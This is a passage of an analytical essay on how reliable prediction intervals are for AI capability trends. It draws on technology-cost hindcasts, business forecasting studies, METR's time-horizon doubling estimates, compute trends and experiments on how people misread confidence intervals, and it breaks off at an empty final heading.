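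If 63% of each shock recurred at the next release, the random-walk interval in the ten-model example would widen from ±2.6 to ±3.4 years. The confidence interval for the line was ±0.9 years, and it would contain the outcome less than half the time if AI models departed from their trend the way these costs did.

Farmer and Lafond's test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. They kept only technologies whose costs fell over the whole record, including the years they then forecast. This excluded nuclear power, whose costs rose, but a forecaster at the start of the nuclear record couldn't have known to leave it out. The test was also unevenly weighted, with US milk and its 79 years of data providing about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts, though the results were similar when every technology had equal weight.

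### Whether departures from a trend fade

The textbook prediction interval assumes that departures from a trend fade at once, whereas in a random walk they last. Ten data points are too few to tell which is right, but thousands of hindcasts are enough. One year ahead, the two assumptions imply errors of almost the same size. At 20 years, Farmer and Lafond's squared errors were about twice what a random walk predicts and roughly ten times what they would have been if departures faded at once.

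Departures from these technology trends therefore mostly persisted. After a year of unusually low costs, the best forecast started from the new, lower cost, not the old trend line. If AI behaves the same way, an unusually strong model should raise the forecast for later models too, except for any part of its result that is measurement error.

Farmer and Lafond concluded that changes of trend in the cost records were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. The records contain several clear changes, which they did not model separately, so the pooled errors already include their effect. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons, but the bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

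When Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record behind their forecasts from 4 yearly changes to 16, errors also shrank by about as much as they should if growth rates are stable. This supports METR's choice to fit a line back to 2019, provided that AI's growth rate is as stable as those in their data.

AI has also improved faster than any technology in these data. The fastest improvement in the collection was in DNA sequencing, whose cost halved about every ten months, while METR's time horizons doubled every seven months even on the slower 2019–2025 trend. Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, with the standard deviation of the yearly shocks roughly three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in logarithms. If that ratio held for AI, the ten-model example should have yearly shocks of about 1.5 doublings, nearly twice what it assumes. Nobody knows whether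 it does, because Farmer and Lafond had no explanation for the pattern.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for solar panel prices shows how wide an interval from a tested method can be, even with a long record. They used 33 yearly changes, over which prices had fallen by about 10% a year. If that trend continued from 2013, the price would fall by more than 80% by 2030, but they put about a 5% chance on the 2030 price being higher than the 2013 price.

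*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested whether forecasts improve when they are based on a presumed cause of progress, total production, instead of time. It used Wright's law, under which costs fall as total production grows, and the forecasts were only slightly better than those from time trends. When one method predicted too much progress, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount, so two forecasts based on different variables can agree and both be wrong.

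### Business and economic series

Researchers have tested prediction intervals on business and economic series and found them too narrow, even though prediction intervals include the scatter that METR's confidence interval leaves out.

The M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods, tested them on 1,001 time series. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* compared how often observations fell outside the intervals during fitting and during forecasting. The share was close to nominal during fitting but much higher during forecasting for the great majority of series, horizons and methods. A confidence band on an AI chart can likewise contain about the right share of past models and still be too narrow for future ones.

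*A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000) applied exponential smoothing, which forecasts a series from its past values and gives recent ones more weight, to data from this contest and a later one called M3. Rob Hyndman later reported in a blog post, Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), that the nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes in data held back from the fit. They therefore missed about three to six times as often as they should have. If the errors were normally distributed, the intervals would have needed to be 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide to contain 95% of outcomes.

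Hyndman blames missing sources of uncertainty. A forecast can go wrong because of random error, errors in the estimated parameters, a wrong choice of model, or a change in the process that produced the data. He writes that the usual intervals include only random error. METR's bootstrap covers parameter error instead, and neither kind of interval allows for a wrong model or a change in the process.

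Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, discussed why intervals tend to be too narrow, and his 1998 chapter gives five possible reasons:

- The errors may not be normally distributed, for example because of occasional extreme values.
- The forecast may depend on other quantities that also need forecasting, as a forecast of time horizons can depend on future computing power.
- The forecaster may have chosen the wrong model.
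- Even if the model is right, the forecaster has to estimate its parameters.
- The process may change, as many economic series did after the 1973 oil crisis.

Chatfield considers parameter uncertainty less important than the choice of model, though it can matter in records with fewer than about 50 observations. METR's 2025 line was fitted to only 12 AI models. A bootstrap or a textbook formula can account for parameter uncertainty, but not for the choice of model. A model can also look much more accurate on the data it was fitted to than it is on new data. Chatfield and a colleague fitted neural networks to a well-known set of airline data, and the one-step-ahead errors on new data were typically about twice as large as the errors in fitting. The ratio was worse for more complicated networks. This supports Kwa and colleagues' preference for a curve with only two parameters, but the simplest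 curve can still be the wrong one.

No remedy is fully satisfactory. Chatfield notes that a realistic 95% interval may be too wide to be of much practical use. Another statistician proposed publishing 50% intervals, which are less sensitive to extreme values and wrong assumptions. Chatfield disliked this because half of all outcomes would then fall outside the interval. He also reports that intervals based on judgement are generally too narrow, so forecasters can't rely on judgement to correct a formula they distrust.

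### Intervals from a forecaster's past errors

Forecasters can instead measure the errors in their past forecasts and assume that future errors will be about as large. Williams and Goodman published this method in 1971 and tried it on forecasts of the number of business telephone lines in service. Meteorologists now use the same idea to draw the "cone of uncertainty" around a hurricane's expected path.

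Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested it on the US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Outlook*. This report projects quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales decades ahead, and had done so since 1982. Kaack and colleagues chose 18 of these quantities. The method has four steps:

1. Take every past outlook and compare each projection with what happened. For most quantities, the error is the projection divided by the actual value, minus one. For prices, it is the difference between their logarithms.
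2. Group the errors by how many years ahead the projection was, because errors grow with distance.
3. Measure the spread of the errors in each group.
4. Put that spread around the newest projection for the same number of years ahead.

The logarithmic errors in projections of nominal oil prices had a standard deviation of 0.23 at one year, 0.58 at five years and 0.99 at 12 years. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval runs from about a third of the projected price to three times it at five years, and from about a seventh to seven times it at 12 years. Projections of petroleum consumption were much more accurate, with a 95% interval of roughly ±28% at 12 years.

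This method doesn't require a theory of why forecasts fail. A bug in the model, a wrong trend shape and an unexpected recession all add to the recorded errors. But each is weighted only by how often it occurred in the past, so the method requires the pattern of errors to stay stable. Kaack and colleagues cite Lee and Scholtes (2013), *Empirical prediction intervals revisited*, for this condition.

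Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of building the range. They started with the record up to 2002 and tested the ranges on outlooks from 2003 to 2014, excluding 2009. They used the continuous ranked probability score, which is better when a forecast puts more probability close to what happened. A range therefore scores badly if it misses the outcome or is needlessly wide. For a single-number forecast, the score equals the size of the error.

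| How the range is built | Quantities for which it scored best |
|---|---|
| Normal curve with the spread of past forecast errors | 9 |
| The past errors themselves, shifted so that their median is zero | 4 |
| Normal curve with the spread of past changes in the quantity | 3 |
| The past errors themselves, unshifted | 2 |

The normal curve based on past errors was best for nine of the 18 quantities and second best for five.

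The unshifted errors did worst because they include any past tendency to project too high or too low. Correcting for that tendency improved the central forecast for only two quantities, coal production and residential energy use. The size of past errors was a better guide to future errors than their direction, because their direction could change. For example, the agency projected coal prices too high for many years and then too low for many years. Forecasters who find they have underestimated AI progress can therefore reasonably expect their next error to be of similar size, but they should be wary of assuming it will be in the same direction.

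Kaack and colleagues also tested the high and low scenarios that the agency published with each outlook. On average, the range between the highest and lowest scenario contained only about 14% of outcomes. The agency never gave this range a probability, and each scenario changed only one or a few assumptions. Each row of METR's chart of milestone dates also changes only one kind of input.

The best past-error or past-change method outperformed the scenarios for every quantity. Kaack and colleagues also ran a comparison more favorable to the scenarios, treating the distance to the farthest scenario as one standard deviation, which assumes that about a third of outcomes will fall outside that range. The better methods still clearly outperformed the scenarios for every quantity except petroleum consumption.

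*Empirical prediction intervals applied to short term mortality forecasts and excess deaths* tested whether 95% intervals contained 95% of outcomes, which a better score doesn't prove. It used data from 23 countries for 2016 to 2018. Two versions of a method that builds intervals from past forecast errors covered 91% and 86% of annual outcomes. Intervals from a standard statistical model covered 93%, but from December to February their coverage fell to 85%, below that of both past-error versions.

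Intervals can come close to their nominal coverage when outcomes arrive quickly. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) used electricity readings taken every 15 minutes from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China. Methods that kept adjusting their intervals as new errors came in had close to the intended 90% coverage. Each day provides 96 new readings, so a method can widen an overly narrow interval within days. A forecaster of AI milestones would have to wait years for that many outcomes.

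### What AI would need for the same tests

In these fields, intervals based on a fitted model tend to be too narrow, but the size of the shortfall can't be assumed to be the same for AI. The technology hindcasts cover costs, most of which changed slowly, and the business forecasts are mostly short-term and cover established quantities. Both could understate the errors to expect in AI, a young field whose products may speed up its own research, or overstate them if AI's underlying trend is steadier than a typical product's cost.

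Repeating Farmer and Lafond's test on METR's trend would produce very little evidence. The eight yearly values from 2019 to 2026 would allow three hindcasts by their method, two of them one year ahead and one two years ahead. Their milk series alone allows 2,701 without the 20-year limit. Treating each of the 12 frontier models in METR's 2025 line as a step gives 21 hindcasts, but they overlap heavily and all come from one trend, so if growth changed in 2024, that change would affect many of them.

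Farmer and Lafond compensated for short records by pooling technologies, many of which had fewer than 20 years of data. An equivalent test for AI would need dozens of trends with different causes, each with at least seven regularly spaced measurements and preferably many more. METR's study of nine benchmarks is a start, but the same companies, training methods and growth in computing power affect most AI benchmarks, so their forecast errors are likely to be correlated.

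Each trend would also need a constant unit. Farmer and Lafond had this problem with televisions, whose quality improved so much that their prices are hard to compare over time. METR's unit can shift when it changes its tasks, and its current suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A hindcast checks a forecast against a measured outcome, so the same measurement would have to stay reliable as models improve.

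The past-error method also needs forecasts that people made before they knew the outcome. Kaack and colleagues had about 30 errors for each of the shorter forecast horizons and called even that "very small". If METR published a forecast every month of what the longest time horizon would be a year later, it would have 30 errors in about three and a half years. But those errors would cover only three separate years, so a single surprise could affect a dozen of them. For forecasts three years ahead, covering three separate periods would take nine years.

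Such forecasts would have to predict a value for a fixed date, as Cotra did when she forecast the longest horizon at the end of 2026. A series of these forecasts produces errors at every lead time, whereas a milestone forecast produces only one outcome, possibly after years. Forecasters would also need to archive each forecast and keep their method reasonably stable, since errors from a discarded method are weaker evidence about the current one.

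Kaack and colleagues' normal curve based on past changes doesn't require any past forecasts, and they recommend it when the forecasting record is short. It was best or second best for 11 of their 18 quantities. A forecaster could apply it to AI now by measuring how much the growth of the time horizon has varied over one, two or three years and putting that spread around the trend. The eight yearly values give seven one-year changes but only five three-year changes, which overlap.

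## How intervals on AI trends have held up

METR's interval for the one-month date assumes that the trend keeps the same form. Too few AI forecasts have resolved to measure how often intervals contain the actual outcome, but a handful of published trends and forecasts with specific dates are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The 2018 compute trend

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) plotted the computing power used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. The largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold by the time of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. The line of best fit implied a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold growth a year.

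OpenAI gave no interval for the doubling time. It aimed to estimate each system's compute to within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size hardly affect the doubling time, because 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings. If the estimate at one end of the record were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months, so an interval that allowed only for such errors would have looked very precise.

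OpenAI warned that past trends can't show how long growth will last, though it also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. Two months later, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) called the growth rate "astoundingly fast" and considered what would follow if it continued.

The trend in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" chart didn't continue. A forum note from 2021, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer training runs to the chart and found less than one doubling of compute between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten.

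Growth in the largest training runs fell further behind the tenfold-a-year trend. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations to train. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, published in 2024, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵. The largest training runs had therefore grown about 130-fold in the five and a half years before GPT-4's release in March 2023. At tenfold a year, they would have grown about 250,000-fold. Epoch AI recommends summarizing recent growth as four to five times a year, or a doubling every five to six months.

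Part of the error came from the last points on OpenAI's chart. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master "single-handedly warp the trend", making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. But when Epoch AI left both out, it still found a slowdown, to 4.2-fold growth a year (90% interval 3.6 to 4.9). So the 2018 slope was too steep because of both scatter and a real slowdown. Even with about six more years of data, Epoch AI's 80% interval for the date of that slowdown ran from October 2016 to August 2019.

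Epoch AI also checked what a forecaster would have predicted from models released before June 2020. Compute for all notable models had been growing 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 3.8. For frontier models (those among the ten largest at release), the rate was 6.9-fold, with an interval of 5.9 to 8.0. Epoch AI estimates that compute grew about 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, which is above the first interval and below the second.

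This may not have been a miss. If GPT-4 used half as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, growth was 3.5-fold a year, which is inside the lower interval. Epoch AI also suggests that a forecaster would have used the whole range from threefold to sevenfold, which contains the outcome. That range is so wide because the slope depended on which models were included, and neither interval accounted for the uncertainty from that choice.

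### METR's slope on new tasks

METR's slope dates from March 2025, so there has been less time for it to prove wrong. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, for which it tested 14 models on its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. It also recalculated the doubling time over three periods and gave 95% intervals for some of them.

| Models included | Old tasks (version 1.0) | New tasks (version 1.1) |
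|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

Over the full record, the new estimate of 197 days is close to the 2025 estimate of 207 days and within its range of 166 to 240. This is a weak test, because most of the models in the new fits were also in the old one. METR retested no model from before 2023, so the 197-day figure combines its new results with the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

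For the period since 2023, however, the doubling time is 131 days, and its whole interval is below the 2025 range. Growth was fastest in the models from 2024 onward, but METR gave no interval for it.

Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the old tasks, growth since 2024 is 1.8 times as fast as growth over the full record. Switching to the new tasks makes it another 1.2 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the speed-up therefore appears without any new tasks. For the period since 2023, by contrast, the new suite accounts for more than half of the speed-up. (These shares are approximate, because METR tested fewer models on the new suite.)

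The new tasks steepened the trend line by lowering its start and raising its end. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Three of the four new values were within the model's old error bar, yet the doubling time since 2023 shortened by a fifth. METR has no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so it suspects the added ones differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

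The old interval for this period, 129 to 211 days, was meant to show how much the doubling time might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The new estimate came within two days of the interval's lower end, even though 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them in revised form. The bootstrap treats tasks as random draws from a fixed pool, and the tasks METR added may have changed that pool.

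Changing the testing software made less difference overall, though it could noticeably affect an individual model's result. On the same set of older tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 122 minutes in METR's previous testing system and 164 minutes in the new one.

Evidence from other measures makes it unlikely that the whole speed-up is an artifact of METR's tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined METR's horizons, Epoch AI's capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, scored their predictions of later results, then added one more result and repeated this.

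Three of the four measures had sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best predictions came from two lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate.

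WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't focused on in recent training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to reliably detect a change in the trend. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers.

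Epoch AI's two-line fit also benefits from hindsight. In 2023 a forecaster would have had to guess that a new kind of model was coming, when it would arrive, and how much steeper its trend would be.

### Two recent models and their error bars

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a time horizon of about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours. The time horizon therefore doubled 3.6 times in about a year, or once every 100 days. At the 2025 paper's rate of one doubling every 207 days, the same increase would have taken two years.

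| Model | Released | Time horizon | Interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

If the errors in the first two horizons are independent, the doubling time between them could be from about 55 to 160 days. That whole range implies faster growth than METR's 2025 interval. But the calculation ends on Opus 4.6, an unusually strong result, so it will exaggerate growth. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd placed Opus 4.6 slightly above the recent trend at a 50% success rate, though within the error bars, and on the trend at 80%.

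The error bars have widened because METR is running out of difficult tasks. Cotra reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Once a model can do most of the long tasks, a few lucky or unlucky attempts change its estimated horizon by many hours. How long those tasks take people is also uncertain, since METR had measured this for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. METR's Joel Becker called the width of the Opus 4.6 interval "real uncertainty" in Sky News' *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

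METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its measurements page in May 2026, with a notice that figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper end of the model's interval therefore means little, but the lower end, 8.5 hours, is still informative because it is above the earlier trend. If time horizons had kept doubling every 207 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they would have reached about four hours by April 2026, and only seven hours even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's true horizon was at the top of its error bar.

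### Forecasts with a date attached

In January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she guessed instead that it would be more than 100 hours on the kind of software tasks METR uses, if anyone could still measure it. Besides the Opus 4.6 result, she cited AI agents that had written a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months.

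She may have abandoned her first range too quickly. According to Faisal's account of METR's November update, the best models have reached about one work week, or 40 hours, the top of that range. At the update's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 50 hours by the end of December, roughly twice her January median and half her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks changed in between. A result outside the January range would not discredit that forecast, since outcomes should fall outside a 20th-to-80th percentile range 40% of the time.

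Forecasts of rapid growth have also missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours.

Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. The 2024 figure is about twice what METR's researchers had estimated from that year's models, so a slope fitted to a single year is unstable.

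Benchmark scores are easier to check than time horizons, because developers publish them with each new model. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, forecast scores for January 2026 in two steps:

1. They fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two AI answers is better, against release date.
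2. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a score on a particular benchmark.

They chose this method partly because of how it performed on past data. They tested each method on 38 earlier models and six benchmarks by fitting it to the older models and predicting the scores of the newer ones. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points with this method and 12.5 when they predicted scores directly from release dates. One other method did slightly better, but it needed scores that developers of leading models don't always publish.

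On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the forecast for January 2026 was 87% for models in the best publicly known setups. Claude Opus 4.5, a milestone in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), scored about 81% in November 2025. The six-point miss is smaller than the method's typical past error. It is more surprising that the forecast was too high, since Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low because it ignored the gains from letting models compute for longer on each problem. They had also assumed that scores could reach 100%, which would make the forecast too high if some of the problems are faulty.

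Their second forecast, 54%, was for models in one simple setup with a limit of 50 messages. Scoring it requires running new models in the same setup, because developers report results from setups they have tuned.

Forecasts of more distant milestones cannot be scored yet. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check calibration. They report that, between surveys one year apart, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. Different wordings of the same question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

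### A further acceleration at Anthropic

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Time horizons were already growing faster than their long-run average in that period, so this would be a second acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, just below the interval.

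METR suggests that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Either way, the choice of models again moved the estimate outside an interval calculated for a fixed set of models. METR's own range of 1.3 to 3, which it based on judgement, was wider than the calculated interval.

The shape of the trend depends heavily on whether Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in the growth rate, but the unreleased models show a steeper slope, which would matter more for distant milestones.

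How long the acceleration will last depends partly on its cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If that is right, growth could remain fast for as long as AI keeps providing that help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

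Kinniment and colleagues have since published new time horizons, which don't clearly show a second acceleration. They report a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, almost the same as the 109 days that METR found on its old tasks for models from 2024 onward. But a line through several years of models would be slow to reflect a change that began in October 2025, and points on Anthropic's index don't convert directly into doublings of the time horizon. The update also covers only public models.

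### Did the interval fail?

On one reading of this record, METR's slope interval failed. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025. Doubling every 166 days, the fast end of the 2025 interval, would have raised the best horizon to only about 21 hours by November 2026. METR's figure for the best models is about twice that, which implies a doubling every 131 days or less since o3. Starting from o3 favors the old trend, because o3 was already well above the trend line.

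The other reading is that the long-run trend still holds, despite a period of faster growth. A line fitted to every model since 2019 still has a doubling time of about 196 days, and the interval was for that long-run doubling time. This reading is close to Kwa's defence of the paper, and it describes the past correctly. But a line fitted to six or seven years of growth will keep nearly the same slope for some time even if growth has permanently sped up, so the stable long-run figure is little help in predicting which rate will apply next.

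The compute trend shows the risk of simply switching to the recent rate. By 2018, compute had been growing fast for about six years, and anyone who extended that rate was soon wrong by orders of magnitude. Using the longer record wouldn't clearly have been better, because compute doubled only about every two years in OpenAI's data for 1959 to 2012, and the rate after 2018 fell between the two. For time horizons, extending the recent rate has so far given better predictions than extending the long-run one.

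I would expect the two readings to differ most about the milestone date, but they differ less than they seem to.

 

Forty hours is about two doublings short of the one-month threshold. At 110 days per doubling, the best models would reach it around July 2027. If the doubling time immediately returned to 207 days, they would reach it in early 2028, still before the mid-2028 start of METR's 80% interval.

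The date would fall inside that interval only if each doubling took more than nine months, which is slower than the slow end of METR's slope interval, or if the current horizon has been mismeasured. If the best models' true horizon is about 23 hours, which is quite possible given the size of recent error bars, a return to the old rate would put the milestone in mid-2028.

The evidence for a real speed-up is fairly strong, because the speed-up appears on METR's old tasks, on two other measures and in the models released since. There is much less evidence about whether it will last.

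### Measurements that would decide

Results from new models will eventually distinguish the two rates. After a year, the horizon would be about three times as long with a doubling time of 110 days as with one of 207 days. A year of releases would probably be enough to tell the rates apart if the error bars were like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but might not be if they were like Opus 4.6's. In that case, testing more models on the same tasks would help only a little because their estimates would share the same errors.

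Better measurements therefore require longer tasks, but the Time Horizon 1.1 suite contains no month-long ones. The November update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America, but these times are estimates. Measuring the time for a 167-hour task with three successful attempts would take about 500 hours of skilled work, and doing the same for 30 such tasks would take one person about seven and a half years.

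METR would also need to run old and new models on the same tasks, so that the effect of changing the tasks isn't mistaken for a change in the pace of progress. It had results for 33 models on the old suite but retested only 14 on the new one, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. It tested two models on the new suite shortly before they became unavailable. Continued access to retired models would make the long-run slope much easier to check.

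Cotra notes that a month-long project can usually be divided among several people, while a one-hour task is hard to split. If AI agents can divide projects in the same way, an agent that handles 80-hour tasks reliably might make progress on much larger ones, and its time horizon could rise sharply without a matching gain in ability. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring tasks by how long a large team would need, rather than one person. The two times have been nearly the same on METR's tasks so far, but they could diverge before the one-month threshold. A steeper trend would then partly reflect the use of one person's time as the unit, and METR would need both times for its longest tasks to tell how much.

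## How readers understand these intervals, and what reporting helps

METR states in its paper, both in the text and in a chart caption, that the milestone date assumes the trend continues. People who favor conditional intervals think this is enough, since readers can add their own doubts about the trend. But to do that, readers must notice the condition, know what the interval covers, and widen it by roughly the right amount. Researchers have tested how people read such intervals, but they used treatment effects and regression results rather than AI dates.

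### A contest with boulders

For *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They imagined a contest in which whoever slides a boulder farther across ice wins 250 "Ice Dollars". A standard boulder slides 100 meters on average, and participants could rent a special one that averages 104. Individual slides vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 15 meters, so the special boulder beats a standard one only 57% of the time.

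Every participant saw a chart based on the same 1,000 slides of each boulder. Some charts showed 95% confidence intervals for the averages, which extended about one meter to each side. Others showed 95% prediction intervals for single slides, which extended about 30 meters. Hofman and colleagues analyzed the answers of the 1,743 people who passed an attention check.

Participants who saw confidence intervals gave the special boulder an 86% chance of winning, on average, and offered 80 Ice Dollars to rent it. Those who saw prediction intervals gave it a 67% chance and offered 50 Ice Dollars. The rental is worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who wants to maximize expected winnings, so both groups offered too much. The two groups' estimates of the chance of winning differed by 1.29 standard deviations, which is a very large effect, and their offers differed by 0.57 standard deviations.

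Some participants also read a caption that described both kinds of interval. This part of the experiment most resembles METR's practice of publishing a narrow interval and explaining the remaining uncertainty in words. The caption cut the difference in offers from 30 Ice Dollars to 18, and the difference in estimated chances from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. People who saw the narrow bars still overestimated the special boulder by more than people who saw the wide ones.

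A second experiment, with 1,830 people remaining after the same check, added two displays. One kept the confidence intervals but extended the vertical axis to cover the range of single slides. The other was a *hypothetical outcome plot*, an animation whose frames each show one random slide of each boulder. For the same four-meter advantage, people offered 88 Ice Dollars with ordinary confidence intervals, 70 with the extended axis, 52 with prediction intervals and 49 with the animation.

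Participants then placed 100 balls in bins to show where they thought 100 slides would land. Among people who had seen either version of the confidence intervals, the distributions had a standard deviation of about 11 meters, well below the true 15. If they had read the error bars as the range of single slides, the standard deviation would have been half a meter. On average, people realized that slides vary more than the bars show, but they didn't widen the range enough.

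### Experts make the same mistake

*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and tenure-track faculty. Participants saw a finding with the uncertainty about its average, the variation in individual outcomes, or both. Even highly trained experts could significantly overestimate effects when they saw only the uncertainty about the average. Seeing both made their judgments more accurate and, on average, didn't appear to change their other impressions of the results. Adding a wide range of individual outcomes therefore seems unlikely to make work look weak, as some researchers may fear.

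Soyer and Hogarth gave 257 academic economists a task closer to a trend forecast in *Econometrics and decision making* (2010), a working paper later published as *The Illusion of Predictability* (2012). The economists answered questions about a straight line fitted to 1,000 data points. In one version, the slope was 1.001, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.936 to 1.067, and individual outcomes had a standard deviation of 29 around the line.

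One question asked how likely a person with X = 1 was to get an outcome above 0.936, the lower end of the slope's interval. The answer is 51%, because individual outcomes scatter so widely that the exact cutoff hardly matters. Yet 60% of the economists who saw a standard results table put the probability above 80%. They had mistaken the slope's interval for the range of individual outcomes. Someone who treats an interval for METR's trend line as the range for a model's release date makes the same mistake.

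Another question asked how large X must be to give a 95% chance of an outcome above zero. The table below shows the share of wrong answers to each question. In each cell, the first figure is for the data described above and the second is for data with more scatter.

| What the economists saw | Said an X below 10 was enough (correct: 47 and 82) | Put the 51% probability above 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard results table | 72%, 67% | 60%, 63% |
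| Results table, scatter plot and standard deviation of the scatter | 61%, 41% | 63%, 49% |
| Scatter plot only | 3%, 7% | 9%, 7% |

Economists who saw only the scatter plot did far better, though many complained that they had too little information. They finished in about six minutes, compared with about 11 for those who saw only the results table. Senior economists and frequent users of regression did no better than others, but 51% of econometricians answered accurately, compared with 35% of economists overall. Only 9% of the economists whom Soyer and Hogarth invited completed the survey, and each percentage in the table comes from 31 to 49 people. The figures are therefore rough, but the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance.

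Zhang and colleagues found that showing both kinds of uncertainty worked well, but Soyer and Hogarth found that adding a plot of the scatter beside a results table helped only a little. The layout may explain the difference, because the economists in Soyer and Hogarth's study could answer from the table and ignore the plot, while Zhang and colleagues put both kinds of uncertainty in the visualization itself. A forecaster who wants readers to notice a wide range should probably draw it on the same time axis as the narrow one.

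### From boulders to dates

These results don't transfer directly to milestone dates. With 1,000 slides, the prediction interval was about 32 times as wide as the confidence interval. In the ten-model example, the prediction interval is only 18% wider at the crossing, and the random-walk interval is about three times as wide. A reader who confuses two intervals on an AI chart will usually make a smaller error than the people in the boulder game did.

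The experiments also left out the largest source of doubt about AI dates, which is whether the growth rate will change. Participants had no reason to think that the boulders would start to behave differently, and Soyer and Hogarth told the economists that their model was right. For AI, the equivalent of the boulder game's wide interval is therefore a range that allows for changes in the growth rate.

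Soyer and Hogarth report that an older experiment, by Lawrence and Makridakis (1989), found the same tendency when people judged the uncertainty of forecasts. The participants based their ranges on the estimated coefficients and didn't correctly allow for the randomness of the process itself.

### How people misread METR's graph

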